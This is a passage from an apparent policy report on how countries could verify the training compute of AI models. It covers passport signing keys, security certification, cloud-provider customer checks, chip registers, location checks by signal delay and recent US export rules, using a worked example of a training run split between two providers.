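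ICAO has also run a Public Key Directory since 2007. Each participating state uploads its certificates for passport-signing keys, its revocation lists and any master list it has compiled, and can download what the others have uploaded. ICAO checks that the uploads are properly signed. Each border service still chooses its own trust anchors, because ICAO doesn't order any state to accept a key.

By the mid-2020s about 100 of ICAO's 193 member states had joined the directory, while more than 140 states and other bodies issued electronic passports. Some of the dozens of issuers outside it shared their keys in other ways. Joining the directory also does not ensure that border officers check the signatures, and an unchecked signature does not make a credential harder to forge. The United States joined early and has long required chips in the passports of visitors who enter without a visa. Yet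 in February 2018 two senators, Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill, complained in a letter to the border agency that its officers lacked the software to verify the signatures on those chips.

### Missing keys and false identities

If a state doesn't share its root key, a foreign reader can still display the data on the chip but can't verify who signed them. A forger can buy a blank chip and sign its data with their own key. The officer then has to rely on the printed page, the visa and questions to the traveller. Most border services will still admit the traveller, so withholding the key has little consequence for the state beyond longer queues for its citizens. C could be stricter with AI. If it treated a compute statement signed with an unknown key as missing, developers who wanted to sell there would press their own governments to share their keys.

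A state can also sign for a false identity in good faith, which is a harder problem. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a genuine German passport with a photograph that blended an activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Software might have matched the photograph to either of them. The chip would have passed every cryptographic test, because the passport office made the error before the state signed anything. People also obtain real passports by using other people's birth certificates, and governments sometimes issue passports in false names to their own agents.

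A receiving state can trust an issuing state less even when the signatures on its documents are valid. From 2022 the EU suspended visa-free travel for holders of Vanuatu's passports, at first only those issued since 2015, because Vanuatu was selling citizenship to investors after weak checks. C would similarly need to be free to put less trust in validly signed compute statements from A.

States also revoke individual passports outside the signature system. They can revoke a signing key, which casts doubt on every passport signed with it, but they report lost and stolen passports to a separate database at Interpol, the international police organisation. A stolen passport still has a valid signature, so an officer who checks only the signature will accept it.

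The limit on each root key is worth copying for AI. The governments of A and B would each sign only for providers in their own country, and a directory would pass their keys to C. This would work without a common authority, and a key stolen in one country would not cast doubt on statements from the other. C itself would still have to match the two statements for the split run.

Passports have a safeguard that compute statements lack, because the officer can compare the traveller's face with the photograph. The developer can show C the finished model, and experts may be able to estimate from its size and performance roughly how much compute it took. But they would struggle to tell 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from 1.5 × 10^26, because better data or training methods can make up for less compute.

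### Security products: accepting another country's judgement

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product and studies its design documents. A national certification body, usually part of a government's cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998 with five countries, members recognize one another's certificates, so a ministry in Japan can rely on a Canadian certificate when it buys a firewall.

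The arrangement has about 30 members. Slightly more than half issue certificates and the rest only accept them, so a country can take part without its own laboratories. This would be useful for AI, since few countries have people who can audit a large training run. Members may decline to recognise a certificate where national security is at stake, for example when a product will protect classified information.

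Before a member can issue certificates, experts from countries that already issue them follow real evaluations from start to finish, read the laboratory's reports and question the certification body about its decisions. Similar teams return every few years to check that standards haven't fallen. Unlike the auditors who passed DigiNotar and eMudhra, these assessors do the same work in their own countries as the people they assess, so they should notice when a colleague has accepted weak evidence.

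Assessors may also hesitate to be harsh, since the agency they assess this year could send the team that assesses them later. But a lenient agency lowers the value of every member's certificates, so assessors have their own reason to object. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because problems corrected quietly after a visit leave little public trace.

### Why the members agreed to recognise less

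The seven evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. Until 2014, members recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4, which requires the laboratory to study the product's design in some detail.

In 2014 the member countries lowered the general limit to EAL2. They kept recognition up to EAL4 only for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests for one type of product that governments, laboratories and manufacturers from several countries write together. Certificates from before the change had a three-year transition period. Countries could still issue certificates at higher levels, but the other members no longer had to recognise the part of the evaluation above the limit.

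The main reason was that results weren't comparable. EAL4 evaluations depended heavily on the individual laboratory's judgement, so certificates from two countries could rest on quite different work. The evaluations were also slow and expensive, and manufacturers spent much of the effort on documents. Some products were already out of date when their certificates arrived. The United States in particular wanted specific tests that any competent laboratory could repeat with the same result.

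A group of European states with long experience of smart cards did not want less depth, so they kept a separate agreement to recognise one another's certificates at much higher levels. The group was smaller, and its members knew one another's laboratories well. Countries that want to recognise AI credentials could also combine a shallow agreement open to many with a deeper one among a few.

The 2014 change is a good argument for starting with narrow claims. Certificates that a model is "safe" would bring back the problem of EAL4 in a worse form. A FLOP count is a better starting point, but only with a shared method. The EU's guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so an honest estimate of the 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP performed in A could be anything from 0.63 × 10^26 to 1.17 × 10^26. In a country with a threshold of 10^26, two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether that work exceeds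 it. A shared method, the equivalent of a protection profile, would specify which operations count, which records the provider must keep and how large the error may be.

If the ministry in Japan doubts the Canadian certificate, it can buy the same firewall and ask its own laboratory to repeat the tests. C can't check the split run this way, because repeating it in full would take 50,000 chips for another 87 days. Its assessor would have to work from whatever records the two providers had kept.

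## Cloud providers that identify customers and report training runs

A cloud provider has to know which customer used its chips, and for how long, to bill for them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government build on this by making providers check the identity of their largest customers, as banks have to. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers could measure, and argued that they should also check what customers claim and cut off customers who break the rules.

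In both designs, the provider is the issuer. Its billing records are better evidence than the developer's own figure because the developer can't edit them, but the provider has a conflict of interest because the developer is its customer. Providers already have these records, but US attempts to make providers report large training runs appear to have stalled at the proposal stage.

### Checking the customer

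Egan and Heim would begin the checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, so that they would have affected only a handful of customers in 2023. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a tax number or similar identifier. The provider would also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Egan and Heim take this definition from American rules.

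A cloud provider would compare customers' names with government registers and sanctions lists, ask what the compute is for, and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Unclear funding or a request for far more compute than the leading models need could count towards that profile.

Nobody knows exactly how much compute a customer will use until the work is finished. Egan and Heim expect this to cause few problems, because customers who want thousands of chips at once usually have to negotiate with a sales team. For other cases, they suggest internal warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

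### Records the provider already holds

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied privacy policies to find out what providers collect.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably with slower training |
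| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Partly, probably with slower training |
| Code and training data | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing records alone are enough to calculate a ceiling on a customer's compute, using the EU's hardware estimate without its allowance for time that chips spend waiting. In the split run, the provider in A billed for 30,000 chips over about 2,083 hours, or 62.5 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the ceiling is 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

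To get from there to the 0.9 × 10^26 operations the chips actually performed, the provider needs to know what share of their peak speed the chips reached. It can assume a typical share, or it can measure the actual one using counters built into the chips or the flow of data to and from their memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even published estimates of training compute can easily be wrong. Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. But at a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

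A customer's operations include experiments and abandoned attempts as well as final training runs, so even a perfect count of them would not measure the compute used to train one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute is perhaps two to four times that of its final training run.

A reporting rule therefore has to specify which figure providers must report. If they had to report the ceiling, A would report 2.25 × 10^26 and B 1.5 × 10^26, so splitting the run would not hide it. But the same rule would flag a customer that used as many chips to answer users' questions. The developer could also get around it by splitting the run evenly among four providers, since each would report a quarter of the combined ceiling of 3.75 × 10^26, which is below 10^26.

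### Recognising a training run

A very large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. A chatbot service, by contrast, sends and receives data all day, and demand for it varies.

Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. It distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. Heim and colleagues don't think this result carries over directly to commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary much more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator. They suggest that customers declare what they are doing, that software compare the declaration with the measurements,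 and that staff follow up unclear cases.

The test results come from customers who weren't trying to hide anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against deliberate evasion, and that its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. A split run would therefore be harder to recognise as well as to count.

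Reports on training also miss the compute a developer uses afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another, which compensates by computing longer for each answer. Providers would struggle to apply the same customer checks to compute used after training, because they would face huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long contracts.

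### Reporting and refusing service

Once a customer's training run passes the threshold, the provider tells the government. Heim and colleagues would also let the provider require proof that the developer has notified the government before giving it access to the chips. A provider that finds a false declaration could slow the work, stop it or close the account.

Providers can easily close an account, and already do, but they currently cannot block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Refusing service also affects only future use. If the provider in A discovers on the last day that the developer lied, the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere, and it can take its next project to B unless somebody warns the provider there.

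C's regulator would normally see none of this, because the provider reports to its own government. C would have to ask that government for the report or the developer for a signed copy.

### What the American government attempted

The Commerce Department proposed two reporting rules in 2024 under President Biden's order on AI. It has since shifted its focus to Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

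| Measure | Who would have the duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Cloud providers with foreign customers | No final rule known |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | American developers and owners of large clusters | No final rule known |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the department license remote access | Passed by the House, not by the Senate as of 17 November |
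| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | In force |

The January 2024 proposal came closest to the design in the two papers. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would not have covered American customers. The department could have ordered providers to cut off foreign customers involved in cyberattacks, but not to stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. A presidential advisory committee had already criticised checks on all foreign customers as intrusive, bad for American business and ineffective against cyberattacks.

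The September 2024 proposal would instead have required developers to report large training runs every quarter. An American developer would have had to count its whole run, so splitting the run between cloud providers would not have removed the duty to report it.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for both proposals. The identity checks could return more easily because they also rest on an order about cyberattacks that Trump signed in 2021. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn either proposal.

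The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that the Senate had still not passed it as of 17 November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

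The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

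The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the split run's useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2024 proposals did, but only those from particular countries. A Chinese-owned developer would exceed the limit at both sites of the split run, while a French one could use either site without affecting its provider's position under the rule.

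BIS also expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers therefore check the data centre's customers indirectly, but nobody has to record what a customer trained or how much compute it used.

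The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the bill apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that the restriction has existed since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects that to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, which had thought such rentals were legal.

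### The split run, as each provider sees it

Suppose the January 2024 proposal had become law in both A and B, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the warnings that Egan and Heim suggest. The developer starts at both sites on the same day.

| | Provider in A | Provider in B | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | 62.5 million | 41.7 million | 104.2 million |
| Estimated compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
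| Passes 50% of the threshold | After 48 days | After 72 days | After 29 days |
| Passes 80% | After 77 days | Never | After 46 days |
| Passes 100% | Never | Never | After 58 days |

Both providers notice a large customer, and the provider in A probably completes its identity checks. Neither has anything to report, so their governments would not learn that the run passed the threshold a month before it ended.

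Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a provider could flag any customer who reaches that speed. This would catch a developer who uses 50,000 chips at one provider and then 50,000 at the other, because each stage would run at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If the developer uses both sites simultaneously, neither provider would flag it, because the speeds would be 1.2 × 10^19 in A and 0.8 × 10^19 in B, both below the limit.

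### Ways to add up the halves

If governments lowered the reporting threshold to 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, both providers would report this run. The developer could respond by splitting it across four providers at 0.375 × 10^26 each. With a threshold of 10^25, it would need 15 providers, which is probably impractical. But governments would then collect the names and computing habits of many more companies, including some that train no large models. The two reports would also still be in different countries.

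Cloud providers could identify customers with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character company code already used in finance, whose records often name the company's parent. If two providers recorded these codes, somebody could match their entries even when a developer used different subsidiaries in different jurisdictions. The code itself reveals little, but it would make stolen records more useful because a thief could combine lists from several providers.

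**A common clearing office** would collect large customers' identifiers and compute use from every provider and add up each customer's total. It would detect the split run after 58 days if the reports were frequent enough. It would also give false alarms, because a developer with a final run of only 0.4 × 10^26 may rent two to four times as much compute for the whole project. The loss of confidentiality would be large, since the office would know roughly what every leading developer was doing and would be an obvious target for spies.

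Egan and Heim mention a technique that could reduce that cost, private set intersection, with which two providers can find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. One common version works like this. The providers agree on a large prime number p and a way to turn each customer's identifier x into a number H(x). The provider in A chooses a secret number a, and the provider in B a secret number b. A sends H(x)^a mod p for each of its customers, and B raises these numbers to the power b. They do the same for B's customers in the opposite order. Because

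(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a mod p,

a shared customer produces the same final number on both sides. With the toy values H(x) = 5, p = 23, a = 3 and b = 7, both routes give 14. The providers could then send the clearing office compute figures for shared customers only. They would still each learn that a customer also uses a competitor, which is commercially sensitive. In the United States they might need legal protection as well, because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Egan and Heim take some encouragement from the authorities' earlier statement that companies could share information about cyber threats.

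One option is to require the developer to add up the compute it used across all its providers. New York and the EU already count all the compute that went into a model, wherever the machines are. This option reveals the least confidential information, because the regulator learns the total and the providers don't have to learn about each other. It fails if the developer leaves out a site. A regulator can reduce that risk by making the developer name its providers and asking each for a signed figure, but the developer could still leave a provider off the list.

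The developer's duty is the sensible place to start, with providers keeping records that regulators can request. A clearing office is harder to justify for ordinary regulation but makes more sense between rival states, which would have to assume that some developers will lie, possibly with their government's help.

### Developers without a landlord

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the computing division of such a company to count as a provider, so that a developer can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But the company would still be certifying its own compute use, so a government would need some other way to learn of the machines, such as a register of chips.

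### Resellers and hidden owners

A provider may rent chips to a company that rents them to someone else. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips through an operator in Indonesia. The operator bought the chips only after it had found the Chinese customer. It already knew who the customer was, so it would have learned nothing new from an identity check. The weak point was the earlier sale to the operator, in which the supplier saw an Indonesian buyer.

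The November 2026 rule covers access through such intermediaries, but a customer can also hide behind a shell company, which has no real business. If five people each own 20% of the company, none of them reaches the 25% mark, and a provider would have to find out which of them is in control. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can no longer count on those disclosures to identify who owns American shells.

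### Laws that forbid the answer

An American cloud company with a data centre in B may receive a US government order for records that B's law forbids it to hand over. Such conflicts are familiar in other fields. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that a provider controls, even if they are stored abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. European privacy law restricts the transfer of personal data, which would include the names of directors and owners.

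A treaty could create an exception for compute records. Countries would agree to it more easily if the records contained only a company identifier, chip-hours and dates, which reveal much less about individuals than a full customer file.

### Reasons not to look

A strict provider, like a strict notified body in the EU, may lose customers to a lenient one. Some providers also have a financial stake in the developers they would report on, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Some sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing what a customer runs. The service is legitimate, but it also gives providers a good excuse for not knowing about a training run they would otherwise have to report.

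Legal duties that depend on "knowledge" can give companies a reason to avoid learning about their customers. BIS counters this by treating a data centre's failure to disclose information about its customers as a warning sign. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, Mint reports, citing CNBC. A limit set by a seller can work quickly because data centres need the chips, but a company could rent 49% of its chips to Chinese customers and still be allowed to buy more.

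### What happened when banks had to check

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Regulators barely enforced the duty until 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. That year the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting across the industry rose sharply. Because banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers broke their deposits into smaller amounts or spread them over several banks. Congress made this "structuring" a crime. A similar offence for compute would make it illegal to split a training run to avoid a report, though prosecutors would have to prove that the developer had that purpose.

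The evidence on how well banks' checks work today is discouraging. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors found that it had left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, while three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Checks on shell companies have been weak too. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth they asked for none. Meanwhile, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

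Compute providers have an easier task than banks in one respect. A bank has to find suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones, whereas only a few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and each run lasts for weeks. Providers could investigate every such customer thoroughly. However, they get less help from governments than banks do. Financial regulators have common international standards and a public list of countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group.

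A similar network for compute would let A and B keep their own providers' reports and compare them without a world office. But financial intelligence units mostly exchange information about people one of them already suspects. Neither half of the split run would look suspicious by itself, so the offices in A and B would have to routinely compare reports on all large customers.

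## Registers of AI chips and their owners

Reports from cloud providers do not cover developers that own their machines, and the owner of a secret data centre would report nothing. To confirm that the developer of the split run used no more than 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, C's regulator would have to know which other chips the developer could have used.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want to locate the chips before checking what they compute, because compute accounting can't rule out work at an unknown data centre. In compute accounting, a data centre shows that its declared work uses its whole capacity. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because only a few factories make the chips, while developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

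For this purpose the register has to be very nearly complete. Suppose it lists a million chips and inspectors verify everything those chips do, but it omits another 20,000. The register is then 98% complete, yet at the split run's speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the missing chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days.

### The life of one chip

A register entry needs the chip's identifier, model, owner, site and transfer history. Most manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers, but anyone can print a serial number on a different chip. A private key inside the chip is safer. The register stores the matching public key, which an inspector can use to check the chip's signature on a random number. The private key must be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, or a smuggler could move it to another chip.

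No international register of this kind exists. The table combines features of several proposals to follow one chip from the factory to the scrapyard.

| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | New identifier, model and first owner |
| Sale to the provider in A | Seller and buyer, within a week | Owner and site |
| Rental to the developer | Provider | Customer and dates |
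| Resale to a company in B | Seller and buyer, or both governments 14 days in advance | Owner, site and country |
| Breakdown | Owner | Nothing, until inspectors certify that the chip is destroyed |

The buyer has to confirm each sale, because otherwise a company could claim to have sold chips that it had kept. Reports of large numbers of lost or stolen chips need an investigation, since a company could report a theft to hide a secret sale. A broken chip stays on the register because somebody might repair it.

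The rental entries matter most for the split run. C could use them to look up the developer, find its rentals at both sites and at any third site, and calculate a ceiling on its total compute. Without them, C would find two cloud providers in the register but no link between them.

### Three possible keepers

The Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD) is a proposed international non-profit. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes instead that the United States and its allies keep a registry under a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

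The third proposal is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt the development of AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because they think it could cause human extinction. They concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign the treaty.

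| | OHGOOD | Secure Chips Agreement | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | International non-profit | United States and allies | Technical body under a US–China council |
| Who reports | Makers, buyers, sellers and landlords of chips | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Governments |
| Who can read it | Everyone, by default | Participating governments, presumably | The technical body, the United States and China |
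| Main pressure to comply | A deposit on each chip | Loss of access to new chips | Sanctions and, in the end, action to disrupt AI projects |

A public register would suit C best, since its regulator could read the entries without anyone's permission. But a non-profit can't compel anyone to report. OHGOOD proposes a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, which the owner gets back over five years by keeping the entry accurate. On a $40,000 chip, that comes to $400 a year. This may be enough to get an honest company to keep its entries accurate, but a smuggler could easily absorb the loss. A batch of unclaimed deposits would also show officials where to start looking.

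Belfield's registry could start fastest. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough at first, and participating countries already control the supply of the best chips. The registry would probably miss chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.

The US–China draft would require each government to declare the location, type, number, identifiers and network connections of its chips within 120 days, and to update the list every 90 days. The entries would come from governments, though, which are also the parties most able to hide a data centre. The council would at first have two members, each with a veto, so A, B and C would have no vote on how the register works.

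### Thresholds in the US–China draft

The draft measures hardware in "H100-equivalents", each able to perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and limits both chips and training runs.

| Amount | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| Training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
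| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

On the third row the draft contradicts itself, since the article requires approval while the commentary on it mentions only reporting.

Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. A hundred such clusters working together would need only a week, so the draft also prohibits owners from linking small clusters or moving chips among them to avoid monitoring.

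These limits are far stricter than those in any law described so far. The split run is 150 times as large as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, an equally strict chip limit would have to fall to about two H100s after two years, which is partly why the draft also restricts research on better training methods.

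### Testing an entry

The simplest check compares sellers' delivery records with owners' declarations. If sellers delivered 52,000 chips to B and owners there declare 50,000, someone has to account for the other 2,000. Scher and colleagues would use several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data, which could show that a region imports many more chips than its declared data centres need. Belfield would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a chip that disappears, which would give each seller a reason to check the next buyer.

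Records can agree and still be false, so inspectors also have to look at chips. They don't need to see all of them. If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors pick n at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose 300 of the 30,000 chips registered in A are missing, so that f = 0.01. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 30 chips are missing, a sample of the same size has a 26% chance, but 30 chips are too few to matter for a large training run.

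Owners must not know in advance which chips inspectors will sample, and inspectors must check more than the labels. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An owner might also claim to have shipped the chosen chips the day before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests requiring each site to keep every chip it receives for a minimum period.

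### Estimating location from signal delay

Inspectors can also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

kilometres away, where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply after 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't speed the signal up. A chip 3,000 km away needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer over fibre.

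Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Several servers can narrow the area, though a circle with a radius of 500 km often includes more than one country. The method is precise enough to detect a move from Malaysia to northern China, but not a move to a different building.

The test locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of that key as the main weakness, because a thief could put a cheap computer near the server to respond in the chip's place while the chip is used elsewhere.

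### Data centres that nobody declared

All these tests start from a register entry or a sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Inspectors can check a list of known data centres, and any mismatch is evidence. A search for hidden ones has no obvious stopping point, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

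Some chips may be hidden at a declared site, for instance in a secret room, in an area marked as offices, or among the registered chips in a server room. Inspectors with building plans could look for these, but undeclared sites are harder to find.

Electricity use gives some indication of where AI chips are. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Officials could visit that many sites over time. But the sites that could hold 100 chips, judging by power use, include tens of thousands of data centres as well as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Power records work best together with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more electricity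 than its appearance suggests.

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is well below what a search could reliably detect, so enforcing it would depend on sales records and informants. A developer could also split a training run among ten sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing only about 5 megawatts.

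States may try to hide AI chips in data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a data centre, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

People who work at a hidden site are probably the best source of information about it. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

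### American approval for data centres abroad

The United States already certifies some companies in other countries as safe destinations. BIS created "validated end-user" status in 2007 so that trusted foreign companies could receive controlled goods without a licence for every shipment. It opened the programme to data centres in autumn 2024. An applicant describes its customers and security, and must accept visits from American officials.

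The US government issues the credential, the data centre holds it, and the chip seller verifies it. It certifies the site and its operator but provides little information about what customers compute there. The host country has no formal role in issuing it, although American inspectors would normally need that country's consent to visit. BIS can also revoke the status. In August 2025 it announced that the Chinese factories of the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix would lose theirs after 120 days.

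In January 2025 the Biden administration made the status part of a worldwide system, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and gave most other countries a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, roughly what the split run uses. Companies with validated status had separate, more generous limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. One of its reasons was that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Validated status for individual data centres seems to have survived, but it is unclear how many hold it in late 2026.

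### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require evidence of where exported chips end up, through the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. On 3 December its supporters got the last consent they needed from a senator to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

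Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports a congressional committee's claim that the bill mandates location verification. The bill's March text is weaker than that claim. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one. The department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before periodic audits, and wants random inspections.

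The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's product makes his account believable.

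### Nvidia's tracking software

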